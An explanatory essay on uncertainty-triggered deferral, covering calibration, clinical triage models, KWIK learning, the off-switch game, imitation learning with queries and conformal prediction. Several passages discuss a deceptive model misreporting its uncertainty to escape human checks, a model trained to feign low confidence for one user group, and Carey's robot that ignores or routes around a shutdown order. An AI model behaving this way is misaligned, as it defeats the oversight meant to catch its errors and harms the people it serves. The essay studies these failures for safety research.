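# Does uncertainty-triggered deferral still work when a learned system misreports its own uncertainty?

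## What is uncertainty-triggered deferral, and how can its signal be wrong?

Uncertainty-triggered deferral divides decisions between an AI system and the people responsible for it. The system acts alone when it is confident, and otherwise hands the decision to a human or asks a human for help. C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a character-recognition machine should decline to name a character, and later researchers have studied the same arrangement under the names selective prediction, classification with a reject option and learning to defer. Deferral is attractive as a safety measure because the system does not always have to be right, provided it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. This detection depends on a numerical estimate of its uncertainty. In current systems the estimate usually comes from a trained network, so faults left by training can make it inaccurate.

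### The rule

*Multistage machine learning model for automated referral triage in pain medicine* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at the Mayo Clinic from 3,552 referrals to its pain department. The model uses a patient's record to estimate a probability for each of five advanced procedures, including spinal cord stimulation. In the planned workflow, a referral that could lead to several procedures is scheduled under the most probable one. If the probabilities are very close, the software flags the case for a nurse practitioner or physician assistant to decide.

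In general, the system acts if $u(x) \le \tau$ and defers otherwise. Here $x$ is the case, $u(x)$ is the uncertainty signal (any number that should be high when the system is likely to be wrong), and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen in advance. Many authors instead use a confidence $s(x)$, where low values trigger deferral, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) do in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Setting $u = 1 - s$ converts one version into the other.

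The threshold follows from the penalties assigned to each outcome. In Chow's version, which Rabanser (2025) restates in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a right decision has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, and a deferral has a fixed penalty $c$. If the system is right with probability $p$, acting has an average penalty of $1 - p$, so the system should act when $1 - p \le c$ and defer otherwise. If deferring to a clinician has a tenth of the penalty of an error, the system should act only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. This argument assumes that $p$ is the true probability. The rule can still be applied with a network's output in place of $p$, but the argument no longer shows that the resulting decisions are the best ones. Other versions of the rule have safety proofs, which also rely on assumptions about the signal.

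In practice, thresholds are often set more loosely. *AdaSwitch3D*, a system that outlines breast tumours in MRI scans, sets its threshold so that 20% of validation cases would go to a human. This fixes the reviewers' workload but doesn't determine how many of the failures they will see. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* uses two thresholds. The software calls a sample malignant above the upper one and benign below the lower one, and humans review the samples in between.

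### Where the signal comes from

Reading confidence from the network's output probabilities takes the least computation. A classifier normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest of these can serve as the confidence. In a language model, the probability of the words in the answer can serve the same purpose. A language model can also state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "probably". *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) lists such elicited confidence among the methods for models whose internals the user cannot see.

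Disagreement among answers is another source of uncertainty estimates. An ensemble consists of several models, typically networks trained from different random starting points, and a wide spread among their answers is treated as uncertainty. Because training many networks takes a lot of computation, engineers also compare copies of one network saved at different points in its training, or run the same language model several times and check whether the answer changes. Another method uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to estimate the chance of error from the network's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Engineers can also measure how far a case lies from the training data, on the assumption that the model knows less about cases unlike those it was trained on.

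The signal can be a set of candidate answers instead of a single number. Conformal prediction returns such a set, built to contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, and Rabanser describes how a system can defer whenever the set is too large.

### Randomness and ignorance

A case can be uncertain because its outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the system lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). More data would reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no further training or context will improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

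Now take a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with nothing to favour either. The right forecast is again 50%, yet one look at the coin would settle the matter. A common formula separates the two situations:

$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)] + I(y;\theta)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, and $\theta$ ranges over the hypotheses that the learner still considers possible. $\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)]$ averages the unpredictability that remains under each hypothesis and represents aleatoric uncertainty. $I(y;\theta)$ measures how far the hypotheses disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty. Both coins have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, which is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the trick coin. A system that reports only its output probability gives 50% for both.

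The division is less settled than the formula suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner in the same situation as someone holding the trick coin, and show that its epistemic uncertainty depends on which published definition is used. It is maximal if epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the hypotheses, close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses left, and undetermined if it means distance from the training data. The two quantities are also hard to estimate separately in practice. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, covering methods from ensembles to Gaussian processes, estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

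For deferral, the more useful question is whether the human knows something the system does not. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) had four rheumatologists sort 20 constructed referrals into five urgency categories, and all four chose the same category for only half of them. A system that defers one of the disputed referrals gets back an opinion that another rheumatologist may not share. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) treat uncertainty as a joint property of the system and its helper. On their account, the threshold should apply to the probability that help would materially improve the output.

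### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, over many cases. Of all the cases with confidence 0.8, a calibrated system gets 80% right, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ cases into $B$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

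where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the fraction of them that the system got right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their average stated confidence. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

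The table compares three invented signals for the same 100 referrals, of which the system gets 80 right.

| Signal | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | If the system defers below 0.90 | If it defers the less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all 100 (80 right) | 0 | 0.50 | defers 100, acts on 0 errors | acts on about 10 errors |
| B | 0.99 on 50 (50 right), 0.95 on 50 (30 right) | 0.18 | 0.81 | defers 0, acts on 20 errors | acts on 0 errors |
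| C | 1.00 on 50 (50 right), 0.60 on 50 (30 right) | 0 | 0.81 | defers 50, acts on 0 errors | acts on 0 errors |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which cases to defer, because no threshold separates one referral from another, and remapping its values cannot fix this. Signal B ranks the referrals exactly as well as C does, but a threshold of 0.90 lets every error through. Someone with enough labelled cases could correct B by reading 0.99 as 1.00 and 0.95 as 0.60.

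Rabanser and Papernot prove that recalibration cannot change accuracy at a given coverage (the share of cases the system handles alone) if it preserves the order of the cases, because the system still keeps the same ones. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It lowered the ECE but left the shortfall from an ideal ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced that shortfall the most.

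Clinical systems can also distinguish between patients well while giving inaccurate probabilities. The Mayo model reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99 at identifying the patients who had each procedure, but its calibration plots ran mostly below the line of perfect calibration, so its probabilities were mostly too high. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the procedures, the rarest of which only 10 of the 3,552 patients had. The miscalibration still matters because the deferral rule depends on whether two probabilities are close, and their closeness means little if they are off by different amounts.

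Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested several uncertainty signals on a language-model agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. Over 551 hospital cases, agreement among five repeated runs separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of 0.860, against 0.747 for output probability. The team then withheld the patient's history, which meant the simulated patient could give unreliable answers. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement between runs fell with it. The average output probability hardly changed, although output probability still ranked the cases about as well as before. A threshold on output probability chosen on the original cases would therefore have passed a larger share of errors, and the average would not have revealed the problem.

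Deferring cases at random also removes errors, so any ranking of cases needs to be compared with random deferral. In a simulation in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, a model made 222 errors in 1,000 predictions. Sending 235 random cases to reviewers who corrected 80% of the errors they saw left about 180 errors. Sending the 235 least confident cases instead left about 156, so the ranking accounted for only about 24 of the 66 errors removed.

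### Three sources of misreporting

A faithful signal reflects what the system's evidence supports. A calibrated signal can still be unfaithful. Signal A in the table is calibrated, but it doesn't reflect that the evidence apparently supported more confidence in some referrals than in others. Misreporting is any gap between the signal and the faithful value, and it can come from error, training pressure or intent.

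In the case of error, the network lacks knowledge and has no internal sign of the gap. In the experiment with the missing history, accuracy on pneumonia fell while the output probability and the certainty of the agent's wording both rose and stayed above 0.90. Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer. On a harder set of published case reports, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent converged on multiple myeloma for a patient whose high blood calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Purpose-built measures can fail too. *CRS-Triage* (2026), on emergency departments, notes that uncertainty estimates learned from the evidence behind a prediction may not reliably identify wrong predictions.

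Training can distort the signal by rewarding the system for reporting a number other than the one its evidence supports. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a deferral. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 on average, while a deferral earns nothing, so training pushes the system to answer whatever its evidence. Sometimes designers build in this pressure deliberately. Rabanser explains that SelectiveNet, a network that learns its predictions and deferrals together, is penalised during training whenever it answers less than a target share of cases. The resulting score reflects that target as well as the evidence.

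The signal can also be wrong by intent, when someone or something holds one estimate and reports another. A deceptive model might do this to escape a human check. An operator can do it too. Rabanser shows how to train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group of users while its overall accuracy stays high. The system then repeatedly defers on that group's cases under the pretence of caution.

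Deferral by threshold depends only on the reported number, so it works the same way whichever of these sources produced the error. The source matters when someone tries to repair the signal. Labelled cases from the same hospital will expose ordinary overconfidence, but a model that misreports on purpose could report its uncertainty accurately on exactly those cases.

### Missed and needless deferrals

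A signal that understates uncertainty causes missed deferrals, where the system acts on a case that a human should have seen, and one that overstates it causes needless deferrals, where a human reviews a case that the system would have got right. Zhang and colleagues counted both. With a threshold of 0.90 on the agreement between runs, the agent kept 272 cases and got 3 of them wrong. It deferred the other 279, of which it had 49 wrong and 230 right. The agent therefore kept about 6% of its errors and sent 46% of its correct diagnoses to a clinician for review. Using ten runs instead of five reduced the errors it kept from three to one and lowered coverage from 49.4% to 46.3%, but took roughly twice as much computation.

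The two mistakes are seldom equally harmful. *CRS-Triage* observes that in emergency triage, ranking a patient as less urgent than she is may delay urgent care, while the opposite mistake mainly uses up resources. Roberts concludes that a deployed system should lean towards over-triage. Kiyani and colleagues build the asymmetry into the objective, which is to ask for help as rarely as possible while capping the probability that the system acts alone when help would have improved its output.

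Needless deferrals can also do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. On that evidence, overstated uncertainty may reduce accuracy as well as waste time.

Needless deferrals are also easier to detect than missed ones, because a reviewer sees the case and can tell that the system had the right answer. A missed deferral usually gets no review, so the error may never be found. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose therefore defers a small random share of the cases it would otherwise have handled alone, and uses the results to adjust its threshold.

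## What do the proofs that deferral is safe assume about the uncertainty?

Chow's threshold minimizes the average penalty only if it is applied to the true probability. Later researchers have proved more ambitious guarantees for deferral, such as that a learner will almost never give a wrong answer, or that its total chance of causing a catastrophe shrinks towards zero. Each proof uses its own definition of uncertainty and applies to a system only if the system's uncertainty signal matches that definition.

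### Learners that know what they know

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) define a strict standard called KWIK learning. A learner receives a series of inputs, which an adversary may choose. For each input, it either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", written $\bot$, and it sees the correct output only after answering $\bot$. A run fails if any prediction is more than $\varepsilon$ from the truth. The probability of a failed run may not exceed $\delta$, and the number of $\bot$ answers may not exceed a bound $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$.

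Their simplest general method, the enumeration algorithm, works when the data contain no noise and the learner has a finite list $H$ of hypotheses. For each input, the learner computes what every remaining hypothesis predicts. If they all agree, it returns that prediction. If they disagree, it returns $\bot$, sees the correct output and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each $\bot$ removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner can return $\bot$ at most $|H| - 1$ times. The uncertainty signal is disagreement among the hypotheses that fit everything seen so far.

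Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With four patrons there are 12 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner outputs $\bot$ at most 11 times before it can correctly predict whether there will be a fight on any evening.

Now suppose the list is wrong, because Ann and Bob both start fights and Carl calms them both. Ann and Dee come in first. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner returns $\bot$ and sees a fight. Ann and Bob come in next, the hypotheses disagree again, and the learner again returns $\bot$ and sees a fight. Only one hypothesis survives, with Ann as instigator and Carl as peacemaker. When Bob and Dee come in, the learner predicts no fight and is wrong. With one hypothesis left, it will never return $\bot$ again, and because it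 sees outcomes only after $\bot$, it will never discover the error.

The algorithm computed the disagreement correctly throughout, but the inference from agreement to truth failed. That inference is valid only under realizability, the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses the learner considers. The definition of KWIK learning requires the bound on $\bot$ answers to hold even when the true function is not among those hypotheses, although the predictions need not be accurate in that case. A learner with the wrong hypotheses therefore still stops asking within the same bound. Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem, which *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) later took up.

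A longer list makes realizability more plausible, but it can also make the learner ask far more often. Noise also increases the number of questions. Under the bound of Li and colleagues, a learner may answer $\bot$ up to 738 times while learning the bias of a single coin to within 0.05, with a 5% chance of failure. For rules of the form "all of these conditions hold", over $n$ yes-or-no variables, a learner that is allowed mistakes needs at most $n+1$, while a KWIK learner may need a number of $\bot$ answers that grows like $2^{n/2}$. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) treats KWIK, which allows no mistakes, as one end of a scale and analyses compromises between mistakes and $\bot$ answers.

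### The off-switch game

A KWIK learner defers because its algorithm tells it to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a system that maximises expected value would have a reason to defer. In their game a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$ and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait, which gives the human the chance to switch it off. Its incentive to wait is

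$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead, and the averages run over the robot's belief. A rational human allows the action exactly when $U \ge 0$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot's belief leaves some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad. The human's choice works like free information about the sign of $U$.

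Suppose the action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.8 and $-20$ with probability 0.2, and that asking carries a penalty of 0.5, which the original game doesn't have. A calibrated robot uses these probabilities, while an overconfident one assigns the good outcome a probability of 0.99.

| | Honest robot | Overconfident robot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $+10$ | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Expected value of acting | 4.0 | 9.7 |
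| Expected value of deferring, before the cost | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Gain from deferring, before the cost | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Gain after the cost of 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.3 |
| Choice | defers | acts |

The overconfident robot expects a payoff of 9.7 from acting but gets 4 on average. Deferring would have brought it 7.5. With these payoffs, the robot stops deferring once its stated probability of the good outcome exceeds 0.975.

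This result depends on the added cost. Without it, the overconfident robot would still gain 0.2 by deferring, and a robot with no doubt would be indifferent, so overconfidence alone doesn't make acting the better choice in the original game. Overconfidence combined with human error can, even without the added cost. If the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time in either direction, the honest robot still gains 3.4 by deferring, but the overconfident one expects to lose about 0.3.

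Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a subtler kind of error, where the human's choices become more reliable as the stakes rise. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The variance $\sigma^2$ describes the robot's own uncertainty about that value. As it shrinks towards zero, so does the first term, the only one that favours deferring. The robot also needs an estimate of how reliable the human is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the decision to defer as depending on confidence in the agent's own decision and confidence in the human's. An error in either can stop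 the robot from deferring.

In the model, the robot's belief is given and equals the distribution from which $U$ is drawn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a variant where the robot sees a noisy signal of the human's preference. They found that the game was worth most to the human when the spread of the robot's belief matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior, the belief that the evidence supports under the rules of probability. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. The game doesn't include a method for doing this.

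In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that a robot can have the right uncertainty about one quantity and still ignore the human, because an error elsewhere makes that uncertainty irrelevant. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a human parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot knows this. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, so either 2 or $-50$. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot computes the risky action's worth as $2 + 52\theta$. This is either 2 or 54, so the risky action looks better than the safe one whatever $\theta$ is. The robot may learn something about $\theta$ from an order to shut down, but nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice.

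The flipped sign coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of games, and these games contribute $-2.5$ to the average result. The human earns at most 2 in each of the others, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey a shutdown order instead of letting it decide. The human could now ask for the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot took the risky one, which gave an average of 0.9. The improvement disappeared when the robot had a path that avoided the state in which the human could give the order. A large reward for shutting down didn't help either, because the robot then shut down even when nothing was wrong.

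Carey chose the payoffs to make the game a losing one, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not how common it would be. It does identify the assumption that fails, which is that the robot has the correct posterior over what the human wants. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and a more general one by Milli and colleagues, need this assumption. With a wrong reward function or prior, the posterior may never converge on the truth, however much the robot observes. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism whose safety depends on one small verified module instead of on the entire prior and reward function.

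### Asking when models of the demonstrator disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a system that imitates a human demonstrator instead of using a reward function. The system defers to her when its models of her disagree. The environment never resets, even for training, so a mistake can be permanent.

The system starts with a finite or countable set of models $\pi$, each of which gives a probability for every action the demonstrator might take after a history $h$. It gives each model a prior weight $w(\pi)$ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

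$$w(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \propto w(\pi) \prod_{k<t:\ \text{she acted}} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

Only the steps on which the demonstrator herself acted enter the product, so the system never treats its own actions as evidence about her. Next it ranks the models by weight and keeps the $n$th if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of the first $n$. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a larger set, written $\Pi^\alpha$. The system then takes action $a$ with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it:

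$$p(a) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi(a \mid h_{<t})$$

When the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability of querying the demonstrator, who then chooses the action:

$$\theta_q = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

An invented case with three models of a driver shows how the parts fit together.

| | Posterior weight | Brake | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
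| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, models 1 and 2 qualify. The minimum probabilities are 0.5 for braking and 0.1 for continuing, and the system queries with probability 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.05$, model 3 also qualifies, the minimum for braking falls to 0.2, and the query probability rises to 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.4$, only model 1 qualifies. The minimum over a single model is that model's own probability, so the two minimums add up to 1 and the system never queries, however poor model 1 is. The same thing happens at any $\alpha$ once one model holds nearly all the posterior weight.

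The signal measures only epistemic uncertainty, so randomness in the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't cause queries. If every model in the set gives 50% to each of two actions, for example, the minimum probabilities add up to 1 and the system doesn't query.

Cohen and colleagues write $\pi^d$ for the demonstrator's true policy and $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of actions, and prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_q^3\Bigr] \le s_\alpha, \qquad s_\alpha = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\bigl(24\,w(\pi^d)^{-1} + 12\bigr)$$

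The sum over all time is finite, so the query probability must fall towards zero. The true model also provably stays in the top set on every step with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^d)$.

The safety result depends on this second bound. While the true model is in the set, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability, so the true model has a veto over anything she would never do. Adding the cases where the system queries and she chooses the action herself, the total probability of an action on one step is at most $1 + \theta_q$ times what it would be if she were always in charge. As queries become rare, this factor approaches 1. Let $B$ be some bad event within the first $t$ steps, with probability $P$ if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that $B$ happens under the imitator, with the true model in the set throughout, is at most

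$$\frac{t^2 s_\alpha}{\Bigl(\log\frac{t^2 s_\alpha}{27P} - 3\log\log\bigl(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s_\alpha^{1/3}}{3P^{1/3}}\bigr)\Bigr)^3}$$

This bound falls as $P$ falls, but only slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube of a logarithm. It also assumes that the environment and the demonstrator each respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible models. A client leaves if the recommendations become more than 100 times more likely under someone else's tastes than under the client's own. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ and 20 random seeds, the imitator queried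 the demonstrator 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. Clients asked for a recommendation in about three of every eight steps, so the demonstrator handled roughly 4% of the requests.

The simulated run went far better than the bounds guarantee. If all models start with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the true one is below about 5 in a billion. But the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is uninformative because the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The bound on the probability of a bad event over the whole run drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. The theorems show that the algorithm behaves correctly in the limit, but the evidence that it asks a tolerable number of questions comes from the simulation.

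In both the proof and the simulation, the set of models includes the true one. Suppose that a client always insists on a Michelin star, but the designers left out the value 1, so that each feature has probability 1/3 or 2/3. Every model then gives at least a one-in-three chance of omitting the star, so none rules out the omission. Each time the demonstrator asks for a star, the odds of 2/3 over 1/3 double. After about 47 such observations, the value 1/3 falls out of the top set, and the remaining models all give the star probability 2/3. The imitator then stops querying about the star and omits it in a third of its recommendations, and the client leaves the first time this happens.

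Cohen and colleagues state realizability as their first assumption and concede that it is infeasible in many contexts, since no computational model will match a person exactly. They suggest that a close approximation might be enough, but don't prove it. In theory the set of candidate models can be enormous, such as every program that runs in linear time, but researchers disagree about whether deceptive hypotheses could survive in a posterior that broad. The designers must also choose $\alpha$ well below $w(\pi^d)$, the prior weight of the true model, which they can't identify. If they overestimate that weight, they may set $\alpha$ too high and exclude the true model even though it was among the candidates.

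### Asking when the input is unfamiliar

Computing a posterior over so many models is intractable in complex environments. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) replace the posterior with a measure of distance. On each of $T$ steps, their agent sees an input $x$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff $\mu(x, y)$ of an action $y$ is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all $T$ steps. Regret is the logarithm of this product for the mentor minus the logarithm for the agent. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as $T$ grows.

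They first prove that this is impossible in general. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, each with one safe action, so that knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. If the number of sections grows faster than the number of queries, the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess there, and about half its guesses are wrong. Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one falls to zero in the worst case, unless it keeps asking at a constant rate.

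Two further conditions make the problem solvable. One is local generalization, which requires that advice for one input should be nearly as good for a similar input:

$$\bigl|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action on $x$, and $L$ is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. If the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place.

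The other condition limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. It must belong to a known class, which is again a realizability assumption, and that class must be learnable in the ordinary sense. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of decisions the policies in a class can reproduce.

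The algorithm runs the standard learning method Hedge, which weights candidate policies by their past errors and learns from occasional random queries. Before the agent takes the action that Hedge proposes, it finds the nearest input in its memory on which the mentor chose that action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the damage from each one, because a wrong action within distance $r$ of a relevant example does at most $Lr$ of damage. With a suitable threshold and inputs described by $n$ numbers, the total regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, while the number of queries grows no faster than about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

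Both rates become very slow as $n$ grows. With $n = 10$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of steps with a query falls like $T^{-1/42}$, so halving it takes about four trillion times as many steps. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), improves the exponent to $-1/22$ for the same $n$, which reduces the factor to about four million. It also extends the result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Images and text usually take far more than ten numbers to describe, so neither bound would be of much practical use for them without a far more compact description.

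This design does not use the predictor's own confidence. Even if Hedge assigned full confidence to a wrong action, the agent would still ask, provided the input was far from every relevant example. The proof instead requires the distance between inputs to reflect how much their risks can differ. Suppose the risk from a spot changes by at most 0.02 per millimetre, but a learned encoding places a 12 mm spot only 0.1 mm from a 3 mm one. The agent treats the larger spot as familiar and follows the mentor's advice for the smaller one, which was to ignore it. Based on the encoded distance, the proof would put the added risk at no more than 0.002, but the true gap of 9 mm allows up to 0.18. Plaut and colleagues require only that the agent can find the distance to the nearest relevant example in some encoding for which local generalization holds. They leave open whether standard detectors of unfamiliar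 inputs measure such a distance, and they prove that the positive result fails without local generalization.

### Applying the proofs to a trained network

Ordinary training produces none of these quantities. It produces one set of weights and no list of the other hypotheses that fit the data equally well. In Cohen and colleagues' scheme, a single trained network is a top set with one member, so its query probability is zero unless the designers supply a signal from another source.

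Li and colleagues give a small example of how a fitted model can omit uncertainty. An agent travels repeatedly through a network of roads, where the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features with unknown weights. After one trip along the middle route, which costs 13, a regression finds weights that reproduce every cost the agent has observed. The same weights predict a cost of 14 for the top route, which actually costs 12, so the agent stays on the middle route forever. Linear algebra would have shown that the data left the cost of one road on the top route completely undetermined, but the fitted weights give a definite number for that road, just as they do for the roads the agent has travelled.

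A network's signal would not have to match the quantity defined in the proof exactly, because safety depends mostly on the direction of the error. Adding superfluous models to the set that Cohen and colleagues use can only lower the minimum probabilities. These still cannot exceed the true model's probabilities, and the system asks for help more often. Extra hypotheses in a KWIK learner and exaggerated distances in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues also lead to more questions without weakening the protection against mistakes, as long as the person who answers is reliable. Understated uncertainty removes that protection. A designer relying on one of these proofs therefore needs evidence that the network's signal rarely falls below the value in the proof, in deployment as well as in testing. Conformal prediction requires less of the score itself and relies on labelled calibration cases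 instead.

None of the four proofs supplies that evidence, because none analyses how a trained network produces its signal. They define uncertainty as disagreement within a list, a probability in a belief, what remains after taking minimums over a posterior, or a distance, and then show what follows if the system uses exactly that quantity to decide when to defer. They also do not allow for a system that computes the quantity correctly but reports a different one.

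## Does any guarantee hold when the confidence score is wrong?

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds however inaccurate the model's confidence is. It uses the model's scores on labelled cases to set the threshold for deferral. The guarantee is weaker than the one for a KWIK learner because it limits only the average error rate, not the error in any particular case.

### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

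Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With a rule for deferral added at the end, it has five steps:

1. Train the model, then collect $n$ labelled cases that it has never seen. These form the calibration set.
2. For each calibration case, compute a score $s(x, y)$ for the true answer $y$, where a higher score means a worse fit. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to $y$.
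3. Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.
5. Act if exactly one answer passes, and defer otherwise.

With 1,000 calibration cases and an error rate of 5%, $1{,}001 \times 0.95 = 950.95$, so the threshold is the 951st smallest score. If this score is 0.93, any answer with a probability of at least 0.07 passes. If the model gives 0.90 to one answer and 0.06 to the next, only the first passes and the system acts on it. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.15, both pass and the system defers.

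### Why a bad score doesn't reduce coverage

Coverage here means the probability that the output set contains the true answer, not the share of cases the system handles alone. The proof that coverage is at least 95% relies only on counting ranks. If the 1,000 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the unknown score of the new case's true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001 among all the scores. The true answer is in the output set exactly when its score is among the 951 smallest, which has probability $951/1{,}001$, or just over 95%. Ties can only raise this probability.

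The system acts alone only when its set contains a single answer. If that answer is wrong, the set doesn't contain the true answer, and this happens in at most 5% of cases. Cases where the system acts alone and errs therefore make up at most 5% of all cases.

The argument does not depend on what $s$ measures. According to *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage depends on whether the scores are exchangeable, not on whether the model is correct. But the score function must be fixed in advance, and designers may not use the calibration data to choose it, according to *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (2023). A network trained on those data would fit them unusually well, so the threshold would be too strict and would exclude too many true answers later.

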